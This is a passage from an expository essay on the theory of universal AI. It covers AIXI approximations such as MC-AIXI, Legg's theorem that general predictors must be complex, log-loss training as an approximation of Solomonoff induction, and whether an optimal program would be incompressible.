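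However, the system can only make changes that it can prove are improvements. Some true statements have no proof in a given set of axioms, as Kurt Gödel showed in 1931, and a real machine will also miss any improvement whose proof takes too long to find. Schmidhuber's design therefore allows an intelligible first version to develop into something much faster, but does not guarantee that it will. It also does not ensure that later versions stay readable. An engineer would have a proof that each change was worth making, but might still not understand how the new code works.

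### The approximation that ran on a workstation

MC-AIXI, a program by Veness and colleagues, is less ambitious. It keeps the two-part structure of AIXI's equation but replaces each part with an approximation that a real computer can run.

MC-AIXI plans by sampling possible futures. In noughts and crosses, an agent with 9 actions and 19,683 possible board observations would have to examine more than $10^{47}$ branches to look nine steps ahead exhaustively. MC-AIXI instead simulates a few hundred or a few thousand continuations, concentrating on moves that have gone well in earlier simulations.

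For learning, the program replaces "every program" with a much smaller class of models called prediction suffix trees. Each tree predicts the next bit from the most recent ones, and the number it uses depends on their values. For example, a tree might use only the last bit if it was a 0, but the last three if it was a 1. There are 458,330 trees that use at most five bits, and MC-AIXI used as many as 96 bits in some games. It used context tree weighting, which averages the predictions of all the trees exactly without going through them one at a time. Smaller trees get more weight, as shorter programs do in AIXI.

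Veness and colleagues tested MC-AIXI on nine games without giving it the rules. The table lists five of the games, and its last column gives the result of replacing the tree search with a simpler planner that compares only the immediate actions.

| Game | Turns of experience | Search time per turn | Average reward per turn | With simpler planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 | 1.11 |
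| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 0.3 s | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 4.1 s | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s | 0.06 | 0.06 |

These scores are at or near the best possible. In the tiger game, a player who opens a door after hearing the tiger on one side two more times than on the other averages about 1.1 points per turn. In Kuhn poker, which uses three cards, the best possible average against a perfect opponent is 1/18 of a chip per round, or about 0.06. In Extended Tiger, the player has to listen while sitting down and then stand up before opening a door. The simpler planner scored about what it would have got by only listening.

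The ninth game was a version of Pac-Man with about $10^{60}$ possible states, in which the player could see only its immediate surroundings. Running on an eight-core workstation, the program learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. It did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes moved erratically in long corridors.

MC-AIXI matched or beat two rival learning programs on the smaller games, so the definition led to a competitive design. But it needs a great deal of experience if only a large tree can predict the environment well, and "A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation" calls it unrealistic to expect the program to cope with real images or sound. MC-AIXI also had to try random actions while learning, because working out when exploration is worthwhile, as AIXI does, took too much computing.

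MC-AIXI's design is also fairly readable. The program stores counts of how often a 0 or a 1 followed a given run of bits, and a person could check any of them. But Veness and colleagues did not try to show that MC-AIXI was the best possible program for their workstation, so it is not a counterexample to Wyeth's claim.

More recent work has focused on theory. Self-AIXI avoids exhaustive lookahead. It keeps a weighted collection of policies, gives more weight to those that best predict its own actions, and gradually improves its estimates of how much reward each action will bring. According to *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025), earlier work showed that Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI under suitable assumptions, provided it explores enough. This guarantee is again asymptotic, so it puts no limit on how long a real machine would take.

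### Is computing power the only obstacle?

In *Heresies in the Shadow of the Sequences*, Wyeth expects direct approximations of AIXI to lose to heuristics in practice, but only because computing power is limited. He thinks "slightly clever algorithms" and "planetary scale compute" could overcome the problem by brute force.

The algorithms would have to be more than slightly clever. A trillion of today's largest supercomputers, each performing $10^{18}$ operations per second for a year, would perform about $3 \times 10^{37}$ operations. That would be enough for AIXItl to run every program of up to about 120 bits for a single step. Brute force on that scale would work only with a method that skips almost all the candidates, as MC-AIXI does, and much of the method's success would then depend on how it chooses what to skip.

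In 2003, Hutter held a position similar to Wyeth's. He disagreed in theory with researchers who thought intelligence too complicated for a few formulas, but agreed that in practice designers should build in special-purpose methods, probably many of them. He also raised the more serious possibility that evolution, through its enormous search, has stored results in our genes that no short program could rediscover in a reasonable time. It would then be impossible in principle, he wrote, to get an efficient algorithm from a simple definition of AI. This is close to Wyeth's claim about the best program, but Hutter offered it as a worry and did not prove it.

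The usual defence of studying agents with unlimited computing power relies on the history of chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe correctly concluded that a person was hiding inside the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. But he also argued that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer could play perfectly, by following every legal line of play to the end of the game and working backwards. No computer could do this in practice, so he also described searching a few moves ahead and scoring the positions by such things as the number of pieces left. Unlike Poe, Shannon knew what a chess program had to do, even though another 47 years passed before Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

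Defenders of this approach, called unbounded analysis, argue that someone who cannot say how to solve a problem with unlimited computing power does not yet understand it. They sometimes assume a hypercomputer, which Arbital's *Hypercomputer* defines as an imaginary device that can answer questions no finite computer could, however large. Arbital gives AIXI as an example of code that would need one. Hutter argued for AIXI on similar grounds. He wrote that unlimited computing power would make chess trivial, but not driving a car or surviving in nature, because nobody had said precisely what those problems were. He proposed AIXI as a precise statement of the problem.

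Critics in online discussions of AI safety reply that early work in their field assumed hypercomputers and produced solutions that did not transfer to real systems. One of them cites Shane Legg's theorem that a computable agent must itself be complex to predict complex sequences, a requirement that does not apply to an incomputable ideal. MC-AIXI shows that some ideas do transfer, although the criticism was about making AI safe, which MC-AIXI did not attempt. Chess is also a favourable example, because Deep Blue searched part of the tree of moves that Shannon's perfect player would have searched in full. AIXI's equation is less help to an engineer working on a neural network, which has no explicit list of programs weighted by length.

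Pei Wang objects to the definition itself. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, he requires an intelligent system to work with insufficient knowledge and resources. Such a system has finite memory and speed, and cannot control what new problems will arise or how urgent they will be. A program that always takes three seconds to solve a problem does not meet this requirement, because it gives no answer to someone who can wait only two seconds and no better answer to someone who can wait seven.

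Legg and Hutter had considered adding resource limits to their definition and called this "either superfluous, or wrong". They argued that it would be odd to deny that a vastly powerful machine was intelligent just because it had plenty of resources, and that nobody would call a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a human because its brain was smaller. Wang answers that every theory involves idealisation, but that an idealisation can leave out an essential feature of a situation. A system with limited resources may not become more like an unlimited one as its resources grow.

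An example of Hutter's supports Wang, although Hutter used it to explain a strength of AIXI. Suppose an agent receives an encrypted message and the public key used to encrypt it. The key and the message determine the original text, so AIXI could read it with very little further information. On a real computer, factoring the key could take longer than the age of the universe, so a sensible agent would treat the message as noise and spend its time on something else. The best agent with limited compute is therefore not always a less accurate copy of AIXI.

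Legg–Hutter intelligence can still serve as a score. Bounded optimality keeps the scoring rule and applies the limits to the set of programs being compared, so an agent that wastes time on the encrypted message scores lower. Wang's objection is stronger against using AIXI as a design to copy than against using the formula to compare agents on the same machine.

### The ideal as a training objective

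An ideal can also survive as a training target. Engineers train language models to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) and penalise them by log loss. If a model gave the correct token a probability of $p$, the penalty is $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of one half and 3 bits for one eighth. The average penalty is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. If something happens 70 per cent of the time, predicting it with a probability of 0.7 gives an average penalty of 0.88 bits, compared with 1 bit for 0.5 and 1.10 bits for 0.9.

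A commenter under Wyeth's post argued that Solomonoff induction was designed for this prediction problem, and that the only thing missing is an agent that acts on the predictions. The mathematics supports part of this. Suppose the training data come from many possible sources, each with a certain weight. Li and Teng (2026) explain in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* that the predictor with the lowest expected loss is the weighted average of all the sources, updated as the data arrive. If the sources are all computable ones and simpler ones have more weight, this predictor is Solomonoff's.

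The data that language models learn from do not have those weights. Training a model on internet text moves it toward the best predictor of internet text, which is a different ideal. Li and Teng describe a proposal by Grau-Moya and colleagues to bring the two closer by training networks on the output of randomly generated programs and gradually raising the limits on the programs' length and running time. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) makes a broader comparison by treating a language model as one particular Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. But a language model does only a limited amount of computing before each token, so it can't run every program that might explain the text.

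Li and Teng also worked out what happens when training gets close to the ideal predictor without reaching it. A model's expected loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_n(\rho) = H(\xi_{1:n}) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}^n(\xi \,\|\, \rho)$$

where $\rho$ is the model, $\xi$ is the ideal predictor, and $n$ is the length of the data. $H$ is the uncertainty that nobody could remove, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the extra loss from the model's imperfections. If the extra loss is at most $\eta$ bits, the model's total squared error in an environment of complexity $K(\mu)$ is at most of the order of

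$$K(\mu) + \eta \, 2^{K(\mu)}$$

The ideal predictor has only the $K(\mu)$ part. The additional error averages only about $\eta$ across all environments, weighted as they were in training, but it can be enormous in a rare one.

Suppose a certain opening sequence has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in training, and a model predicts well except after this opening, when it makes its next 10,000 predictions of a 0 or a 1 by tossing a coin. Each coin toss adds at most 1 bit of loss, so the expected extra loss is at most 10,000 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.01 bits. An engineer would hardly notice this, but in an environment that always starts with that opening, the model will make 10,000 useless predictions in a row. Li and Teng proved that for infinitely many environments, a predictor can come this close to the ideal on average and still do about as badly as the formula allows. They suggest that this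 helps explain why language models can do well on benchmarks and fail on unusual tasks.

Adding an agent makes the problem worse. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, considers an agent that plans with an imperfect predictor. The agent's choices determine which situations it meets, and it tends to choose actions whose results the predictor overestimates. These may be actions that hardly ever appeared in training, so the predictor's mistakes about them were never corrected. Suwandi proved that the rarity of an environment and the rarity of a course of action can multiply, so the combination can be worse than either alone.

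He also found a limit on the damage. If the total reward lies between 0 and 1, the error in the predicted value of a plan is at most

$$\delta + \sqrt{\tfrac{\ln 2}{2}\, c\, \eta}$$

Here $\delta$ is the chance that the plan leads to a situation more than $c$ times as likely under the plan as in training. With an extra loss of 0.01 bits, $c = 10$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the predicted value could be wrong by up to about 0.24. These guarantees depend on knowing $\eta$, but Suwandi notes that existing arguments connecting language models with Solomonoff induction don't establish the value of $\eta$ for any system in use.

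Solomonoff's ideal therefore applies to limited machines as a standard that training can approach and that theorists can measure distance from. But log loss depends only on a model's predictions, so two networks that give the same probabilities get the same loss, even if one is an orderly list of weighted explanations and the other has no clear structure. This means engineers can train a network towards the simplest known definition of good prediction without making its internal workings simple.

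## Must a powerful agent be complex?

Solomonoff induction has a short definition and can learn any pattern that a program could produce, but no computer can run it. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg proved that no method computers can run is just as simple and almost as general, because very powerful predictors must be complex. If the same is true of agents on real machines, the best one might be too large for anyone to understand.

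Legg's assumptions are generous to the predictor, which is a program that reads a string of 0s and 1s and always outputs a guess at the next symbol. It can use any amount of time, memory and data. It learns a sequence if, after some point, it never guesses wrong again, even if nobody can tell when that point has come. Legg considers only computable sequences, meaning those that some program can print.

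Complexity again means Kolmogorov complexity. For a predictor, this is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions, so rewriting the predictor's code can't make it shorter than that.

### A sequence that defeats any given predictor

Suppose a predictor first guesses 0, then always guesses the last symbol it saw. It will be wrong every time if each symbol in the sequence is the opposite of its guess. The first symbol is then 1, so the predictor guesses 1 next and the second symbol is 0, and continuing this way gives 101010…. A better predictor guesses 0 twice, then always guesses the symbol from two places back. It learns 101010…, but it gets every symbol of 11001100… wrong.

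The same recipe works against any predictor $p$:

$$x_{k+1} = 1 - p(x_1 x_2 \ldots x_k)$$

The predictor gets every symbol of this sequence wrong. A program can print the sequence by running $p$ on the symbols so far and flipping the answer. If the instructions for looping and flipping take $c$ bits, the sequence $\omega$ is at most $c$ bits more complex than the predictor:

$$K(\omega) \le K(p) + c$$

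Making the predictor guess at random does not help. A program can estimate how likely each guess is and print the symbol the predictor is less likely to guess, so the predictor is right about half the time.

Now suppose that a predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$. It never learns its own opposite sequence, so that sequence must have a complexity above $n$. Combining the two facts gives

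$$K(p) \ge K(\omega) - c > n - c$$

If looping and flipping took 100 bits, for example, every 900-bit predictor would fail on some sequence with a complexity of 1,000 bits or less.

The opposite-sequence trick is older than this theorem. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, traces it to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to create a formal logic of induction. Putnam thought that an inductive method should be computable and should detect every computable pattern, and he showed that no method can meet both requirements.

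Sterkenburg argues that the problem remains for a method whose predictions a computer can only approximate, with estimates that improve over time. Anyone who uses such a method has to decide when to stop improving an estimate and act on it. If a program makes that decision, the whole system is an ordinary computable predictor, and some sequence always does the opposite of what it predicts. He concludes that every learning method people can run needs restrictive assumptions, which help in some circumstances and cause failure in others.

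### A predictor close to the minimum length

The lower bound is almost exact. Legg described a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$ and is itself only slightly more complex than $n$. Its designer stores in it a single number, $h$, the number of programs of at most $n$ bits that print forever.

After seeing $k$ symbols, the predictor runs all programs of at most $n$ bits side by side until $h$ of them have each printed $k+1$ symbols. It then finds the first program, in a fixed order, whose output matches the data, and predicts that program's next symbol. Programs that stall print only a limited number of symbols, so once $k$ is large enough, only the $h$ endless programs reach $k+1$ symbols. Programs that print a different sequence eventually contradict the data. Without $h$, the predictor could not determine how long to wait, because a program that has printed nothing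 for a million steps might print a symbol on the next one.

Storing $h$ takes at most about $n + 1 + 2\log_2(n+1)$ bits. For $n = 1{,}000$, that is 1,021 bits, plus a fixed amount of code for the procedure.

This predictor is complex, but its mechanism is simple. A paragraph can explain how it works, and the rest of it is a single number of up to 302 digits. That number must be nearly incompressible, because otherwise the predictor would have a shorter description than the theorem allows.

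The theorem concerns predictors that can learn a whole range of sequences, but Legg also proved that for any $n$, there is an individual sequence that no predictor shorter than $n$ bits can learn. A program can generate such a sequence by tracking how many mistakes each of these predictors has made. At each step, it finds the predictor with the fewest mistakes and makes the next symbol the opposite of that predictor's guess. The predictor with the fewest mistakes is therefore wrong at every step, so every predictor's total grows without limit and none of them ever learns the sequence. A predictor that does learn it must contain information that it could not get by observing the sequence.

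### Predictors that nobody can prove will work

Legg also found a limit on what mathematicians can prove about such predictors. For any formal system of axioms and rules that proves only true statements, there is a threshold $m$ such that, for any $n$ above $m$, the system cannot prove that any particular program learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$. Such programs do exist, as the stored-number predictor shows. Legg put the threshold at around 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and reference computer.

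The argument resembles Gregory Chaitin's proof of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Suppose a program searches the system's proofs until it finds one that some predictor learns all sequences of complexity up to $n$, then prints that predictor and stops. The program contains the axioms, the code for listing proofs, and the number $n$, which takes very little space, since even a million needs only about 30 bits.

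If the axioms and code took 1,000 bits, the search program for $n = 1{,}000{,}000$ would be about 1,030 bits long. Any predictor it printed would have a complexity of at most about 1,030 bits. But a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to a million bits must have a complexity of nearly a million bits, so the search can never succeed.

Legg inferred that research on very general prediction algorithms must eventually become mainly experimental. In *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models*, Legg, Poland and Zeugmann (2008) repeated the argument and concluded that there was "no hope" for a general learning algorithm that people can implement and that can learn any computable data.

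The result rules out one very strong kind of guarantee. Engineers might still prove weaker properties of a powerful predictor, such as that it learns every repeating sequence or never exceeds its memory limit. People can also sometimes understand a predictor without being able to prove that it works. Mathematicians can prove that the stored-number predictor works if $h$ is correct, but above the threshold they cannot prove that any particular value of $h$ is correct.

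### A short predictor that needs too much time

The sequences that require complex predictors are very slow to compute. Legg proved that a single short predictor learns every sequence, however complex, for which some program prints the $n$th symbol in fewer than $2^n$ steps for all large enough $n$.

After seeing $n$ symbols, this predictor runs every program of up to $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps. It keeps the programs whose output matches all $n$ symbols and continues for at least one more, then picks the first of these in a fixed order and predicts that program's next symbol. Once $n$ is large enough, the programs it runs include one that prints the true sequence fast enough to be kept, and the data have ruled out any wrong programs ahead of it.

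A sequence that defeats this predictor must therefore keep reaching symbols that take at least $2^n$ steps to print. For the 100th symbol, that would be about $10^{30}$ steps. Legg called such sequences "practically impossible to compute" and noted that the proof still works with a faster-growing limit, such as $2^{2^n}$. So his theorem does not show that a predictor needs long code to predict data that can be computed in practice.

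The predictor is slow because it runs about $2^{n+1}$ programs for $2^{n+1}$ steps each, or about $4^{n+1}$ steps per prediction. The table shows how long one prediction would take on a supercomputer that performs $10^{18}$ steps per second.

| Symbols seen | Steps for one prediction | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $4.4 \times 10^{12}$ | 4 microseconds |
| 30 | $4.6 \times 10^{18}$ | 5 seconds |
| 40 | $4.8 \times 10^{24}$ | 56 days |
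| 50 | $5.1 \times 10^{30}$ | 160,000 years |

The predictor does not try any 50-bit program until it has seen 50 symbols, so in practice it could never learn a sequence whose shortest program is 50 bits long. Like AIXItl, it is simple only because it uses computing power that no fixed machine has.

Legg pointed out that his lower bound extends to measures of complexity that include time or memory, because flipping a symbol takes almost no time or memory. If a predictor never takes more than a million steps per guess, a program can run it and print the opposite of each guess in slightly more than a million steps per symbol. A predictor that learns every sequence that can be generated at that speed must therefore sometimes take more than a million steps per guess. But "complex" here means slow, and a slow program can be very short, so the extended theorem shows that powerful predictors need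 a lot of computation without setting a minimum length for their code.

On a fixed machine, every predictor therefore fails on some sequence that a slightly faster machine could print. Longer code can change which sequence the predictor fails on, but there will always be one. The theorem does not settle whether making the best use of the machine's limited time requires long code.

A powerful agent probably must be complex sometimes, because stored results can replace calculation. Before electronic calculators, navigators carried books of logarithms because looking up a number was quicker than working it out. Such a book is far longer than the definition of a logarithm, and a machine with spare memory but little time could benefit from similar tables. A table of logarithms is too large to memorise, but anyone who knows what a logarithm is can understand it.

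Legg considered how to make the problem more realistic. Restricting only the predictors keeps all the existing obstacles and adds new ones. Limiting only the time for generating the sequences makes the problem trivial, because a short predictor can learn them all. Limiting memory instead has the same effect, because it also limits time. He thought the only reasonable solution might be to restrict both the predictors and the sequences, and perhaps to consider how quickly a predictor learns, but acknowledged that this would be much harder to analyse.

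His standard of success also differs from Legg–Hutter intelligence, which is a weighted total. A predictor fails his test if it misses a single sequence in the range, but the same failure might barely affect an agent's score. If a 1,000-bit predictor's opposite sequence has a complexity of 1,100 bits, an environment based on it has a weight of about $10^{-331}$. The highest-scoring program might need even that gain, but a simpler one could skip it with no measurable loss.

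### Does the theorem make AI harder to interpret?

People in online discussions cite Legg's theorem as proof that only a complex learner can predict complex sequences. They also infer that AI systems will inevitably become more complicated as they improve, and that the parts they learn will become harder to interpret.

The first step misstates the theorem, which requires complexity only from a predictor that learns every sequence up to a given level of complexity. A simple predictor can still learn some complex sequences. One that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that ends in an endless run of 0s, even if the sequence begins with a billion random symbols. A short program that looks for repetition can learn any repeating sequence, however long and irregular the repeated block is.

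The second step is mistaken because it treats the learner and what it has learned as the same thing. If the repeated block is a million random symbols long, the repetition-finding program must store it, so its memory grows by about a million bits while its code stays the same. Legg's theorem is about the size of the program before it has seen any data, so it implies nothing about the size of what the program learns, let alone its readability.

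Someone could instead treat a finished neural network as the starting program. A network with a billion 16-bit weights contains 16 billion bits. The theorem implies that it cannot learn every sequence whose complexity is much higher than that, but not that the network needed all 16 billion bits for its tasks.

A simple learner can acquire complex content surprisingly efficiently. Legg and colleagues reviewed the guarantees for Bayesian learners, which weight hypotheses and update the weights as data arrive, as Solomonoff induction does. Suppose the true hypothesis is on the list with a starting weight of $w$, and the learner predicts by averaging all the hypotheses according to their weights. Its total expected error over an unlimited number of predictions, using a standard measure of the distance between predicted and true probabilities, is at most

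$$\ln \frac{1}{w}$$

A hypothesis that takes 1,000 bits to describe might start with a weight of $2^{-1000}$. If it is true, the learner's total error is at most about 693, which is less than the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis. Sterkenburg gives a related result that does not assume the true hypothesis is on the learner's list. If a learner averages a million predictors with equal starting weights, its total log loss on any sequence exceeds that of the best predictor by at most 20 bits. The averaging rule is short, but the learner has to run all million predictors.

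A learner that always followed its single most probable hypothesis would be easier to read, but the general limit on its total error is $21/w$, which is far weaker than the limit for averaging. For a hypothesis with a starting weight of $2^{-20}$, the limit is about 14 for averaging and about 22 million for following the most probable hypothesis. Legg and colleagues note that the actual error is much smaller in many important cases, although researchers have constructed examples that come close to the limit.

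Whether an agent must be complex from the start depends on what it can learn from its environment before testing. Suppose a machine has to give out the numbers in a city telephone directory, which contains 23 million bits of random numbers. Its starting program must contain the numbers if callers start asking immediately, but can be short if the machine can read the directory first. In both cases, a machine that answers from memory ends up storing about 23 million bits.

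This simple counting argument supports the forum prediction better than Legg's theorem does. The world contains an enormous number of unrelated facts, and an agent that can recall more of them has to store more. But under Legg–Hutter intelligence, the measure Wyeth suggested, knowing one particular city's phone numbers in advance adds almost nothing to an agent's score, because an environment with that directory built in has a weight of only about $2^{-23{,}000{,}000}$. Being able to learn any directory adds much more, because a short program can describe an environment that generates a random directory, displays it and then tests the agent on it. The measure therefore favours agents that begin with little specific knowledge and learn quickly.

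Some participants in the forum discussions would accept an agent with an unreadable store of knowledge, provided they could read the part that sets its goals. The counting argument is consistent with this, since the goals can have a short description even when the knowledge is vast, but it does not guarantee that the two will be separate in a trained system.

### Content and architecture

A large store of knowledge can still be readable. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky touched on this in a 2008 debate about whether an AI could improve itself very rapidly, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). They disagreed about how much of a system's ability comes from its general design and how much from accumulated content.

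Hanson emphasised the accumulation of small insights, and one of his examples was Douglas Engelbart. Engelbart's team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. He understood the key ideas long before others did and planned to use his tools to build better ones, but his team never became radically more productive than its rivals. Hanson concluded that most tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as key ideas, and that these small insights usually come from a large community of builders and users.

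He also admired Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project to write out common-sense knowledge by hand in a form computers can use. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later comparison of their predictions, quotes Hanson's summary of Lenat's view that "architecture is overrated" and that AIs learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. On this view, people would have to write down enough knowledge for a system to start learning the rest by reading and asking questions.

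Yudkowsky, in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, argued that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero supported his side of the debate. The earlier AlphaGo had one neural network to suggest moves and another to evaluate positions, which it combined with random simulations of the rest of the game. AlphaGo Zero used a single network, trained by playing against itself. Yudkowsky took its success as a sign that humanity's accumulated skill at Go had been worth very little.

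A commenter under *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* nevertheless agreed with Hanson about human content. The commenter said the systems causing the most excitement relied heavily on imitating human experts, with game-playing programs the exception. Go is a special case because a program can generate unlimited practice games from the rules alone. No comparable rules would let a program work out the capital of Peru, so it has to get such facts from outside.

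Cyc and AlphaGo Zero also show that a system's size doesn't determine how readable it is. People wrote Cyc's statements, so a person can read any one of them, though nobody could hold them all in mind and they may combine in ways that are hard to foresee. AlphaGo Zero started with almost no human knowledge of Go beyond the rules, yet nobody can learn its strategy by reading its weights.

By Legg's measure, Kolmogorov complexity, AlphaGo Zero's network may be the simpler of the two. If its training run was repeatable, the training code, the rules of Go and a short random seed would be enough to rebuild its millions of weights. But a machine that stored only this short description would have to repeat the training run before making its first move. Kolmogorov complexity ignores that delay, so it can be low for a program whose usable form is far too large for a person to understand.

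Cyc does not show that the best agent could be readable, because language models, which learned from ordinary text, have become far more capable than Cyc at general tasks. That could be because readable statements are a poor way to store knowledge, or because writing them by hand is slow.

Hanson had expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge and translate it into their own formats if knowledge mattered as much as Lenat believed. The commenter observed that developers mostly retrained their systems from scratch, and counted this in Yudkowsky's favour. People can translate knowledge between systems when they can identify the separate pieces, as they can in Cyc, however many there are. In a neural network, a single fact may be spread over many weights, each of which may also help to store other facts.

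## Would the best program look like random noise?

Wyeth gave no argument for comparing the best program's code to white noise, but there is a good one, which starts from the fact that a fixed machine has limited memory.

### The argument from wasted memory

Suppose a program fills all 8 megabytes of a computer's memory, about 67 million bits. Someone then finds a pattern that lets them store the same program in 66 million bits, including the code that unpacks it. The million bits saved could hold more facts or better rules. If any of those would raise the program's score, the original program was not the best one. The best program should therefore have no pattern that would let someone shorten it, and a string with no such pattern looks like a record of coin tosses.

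Two mathematical results seem to support this. One is that most strings are incompressible. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) proves that fewer than one string in $2^c$ can be shortened by more than $c$ bits. For 100 bits, that is less than one in $10^{30}$.

The other result concerns shortest programs. Chaitin (2006), in *The Halting Probability Omega*, calls a program elegant if no smaller program in the same language produces the same output. Suppose an elegant program of a million bits had a description of only 900,000 bits. A programmer could put a brief instruction in front of that description, telling the computer to unpack it and run the result. This would be a smaller program with the same output, which contradicts the definition. In the notation of Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, where $x^*$ is the shortest program that produces $x$, the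 conclusion is

$$K(x^*) \ge |x^*| - c$$

where $c$ is the length of the unpacking instruction. Shortest programs are therefore almost incompressible.

But elegance depends only on length, and an elegant program may take longer than the age of the universe to run. The top-scoring program for a real machine also has to be fast. Chaitin's result applies to that program only if it is the shortest one with the same behaviour.

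Chaitin also showed that nobody can prove a large program elegant. His proof resembles Legg's argument about predictors. If such a proof existed, a short program could search for it and then run the large program it found. The short program would produce the same output, so the large program would not be elegant. Bédard suggests that the standard axioms of mathematics might have a complexity of about 5,000 bits. Nearly every string of 6,000 bits has a complexity above 5,000, but if that estimate is right, mathematicians could not prove it for any of them. An engineer could show that a program is not random by finding a shorter description of it, but could never prove that a program of realistic size is random.

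### A short description of the best program

The counting result is about strings drawn at random, and the best program is not a random draw. Almost every string of a million digits is patternless, but a short program can print the first million digits of π. A short rule picks out the best program too: go through every program that fits on machine $M$ in alphabetical order, calculate each one's score, and output the first with the highest score. If a computer can calculate the scores exactly, this rule gives

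$$K(l_{\text{opt}}) \le K(M) + K(V) + c$$

Here $l_{\text{opt}}$ is the program that the rule selects, $K(M)$ is the complexity of the machine, $K(V)$ is the complexity of the scoring rule (including the environments and their probabilities), and $c$ is the length of the search instructions.

For example, suppose the 8-megabyte computer plays chess against a fixed set of computer opponents. If a description of the computer, the opponents and the search took 2 million bits, the best program would have a Kolmogorov complexity of at most 2 million bits, so about 97 per cent of its 67 million bits would be redundant.

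Other programs with the same score can be more complex, but only slightly if there are few of them. If $2^t$ programs tie, $t$ extra bits are enough to identify any one of them by its position in a list. Any extra randomness therefore comes from choices that don't affect the score, such as how to fill unused memory.

The computer can't save memory by storing the best program's 2-million-bit description and using the other 65 million bits for something else. It would have to rebuild the program before using it, which would mean scoring $2^{2^{26}}$ candidates while its chess clock was running. The short description therefore doesn't contradict the argument from wasted memory, which rules out only patterns that the machine itself could exploit in the time it has.

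The best program could still look random to anyone with limited time. Stream ciphers, which encrypt data, expand a short secret key into gigabytes of output that, as far as anyone knows, nobody can distinguish from coin tosses in a reasonable time without the key. Wyeth's word "indistinguishable" allows for this weaker kind of randomness, but he would still need to show that the best program has no easily detected pattern.

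### Useful bits that nobody can shorten

The short description fails if no computer can calculate the scores, and none can for Legg–Hutter intelligence, the measure Wyeth suggested. "The program with the highest Legg–Hutter score on this machine" still identifies a program (ties aside), but a computer cannot use the phrase to find it. Bédard draws the same distinction for "the smallest number that no program of $B$ bits or fewer can produce". That phrase takes far fewer than $B$ bits when $B$ is large, but it is not a program that produces the number.

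This exception may apply only to the program with the exact highest score. A computer can calculate lower bounds on Legg–Hutter scores that rise towards the true values, provided that environments that freeze partway through are included. Given the highest score to 100 binary places, a computer could keep improving the bounds for every program until one reached that figure, to within one unit in the last place. That program would score within about $10^{-29}$ of the best. Its description would be only about 100 bits longer than a description of the machine, the scoring rule and the search. So a program that scores almost as well as the best could be compressible even if the best program is not.

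The short description also reveals little about the program when the environment takes a long time to describe. In the telephone directory example, the rule for finding the best program is no shorter than the 23 million bits of random numbers, because it has to describe the callers' questions and the correct answers. For a machine that answers questions about the real world, the scoring rule could take more bits to describe than the machine's memory can hold. The inequality then puts no useful limit on the program's complexity, and the program could be as random as the facts it contains.

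Legg's predictor stores another example of useful bits that nobody can shorten, the number $h$ of programs of at most $n$ bits that print forever. Chaitin explains why such a count is so informative, using the example of a million programs that may or may not eventually stop. A list of which ones stop takes a million bits, but the number that stop takes only about 20. A computer can recover the list from that number by running the programs until that many have stopped. Similarly, when $n$ is 1,000, $h$ encodes more than $10^{301}$ yes-or-no answers in about 1,000 bits.

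Chaitin takes this further with the halting probability, Ω, the chance that a program whose bits are chosen by coin tosses will eventually stop. The first $N$ bits of Ω are enough to work out which programs of up to $N$ bits stop, and no program much shorter than $N$ bits can produce them. Ω is therefore a compressed form of the full list of answers. Its digits carry information but look random because they contain no redundancy.

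A real machine could hardly use such numbers, because it would have to wait for programs that take unimaginably long to stop. Chaitin also notes that anyone can find out whether a program stops within a given time by running it and waiting. On fixed hardware, the useful incompressible bits are therefore more likely to be facts about the machine's surroundings than constants such as $h$ or Ω.

### Why fast programs contain repetition

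The argument from wasted memory leaves out time, which is also scarce. Stored results can save time, which is why navigators used books of logarithms and chess programs save their evaluations of positions. A table of a million sines at 32 bits each would take up almost half of the 8-megabyte memory. A short formula could regenerate the whole table, but looking up a sine can be faster than computing it.

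Programmers also repeat instructions to save time. A simple loop that adds 1,000 numbers checks 1,000 times whether it has finished. If the programmer writes the addition out ten times inside the loop, the computer needs only 100 checks. Compression software would easily spot the ten copies, but removing them would slow the program down. The best program keeps a pattern like this whenever the time it saves is worth more than the memory it occupies.

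Compressing the whole program and unpacking it at the start would not help, because the unpacked program would take up as much memory as the original. The machine would have to unpack each part whenever it needed that part, then discard the unpacked copy.

Engineers now do this with language models. Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *70% Size, 100% Accuracy*, shrank 16-bit weights to about 11 bits each without changing any of the models' outputs. Their software unpacks each block of weights just before a calculation, then discards the unpacked copy. This reduces the language model Llama-3.1-405B from 812 gigabytes to 551. The compressed model can therefore run on a server with eight 80-gigabyte graphics processors, whose 640 gigabytes of memory cannot hold the usual version. Removing redundancy is useful on that server, as the argument from wasted memory implies.

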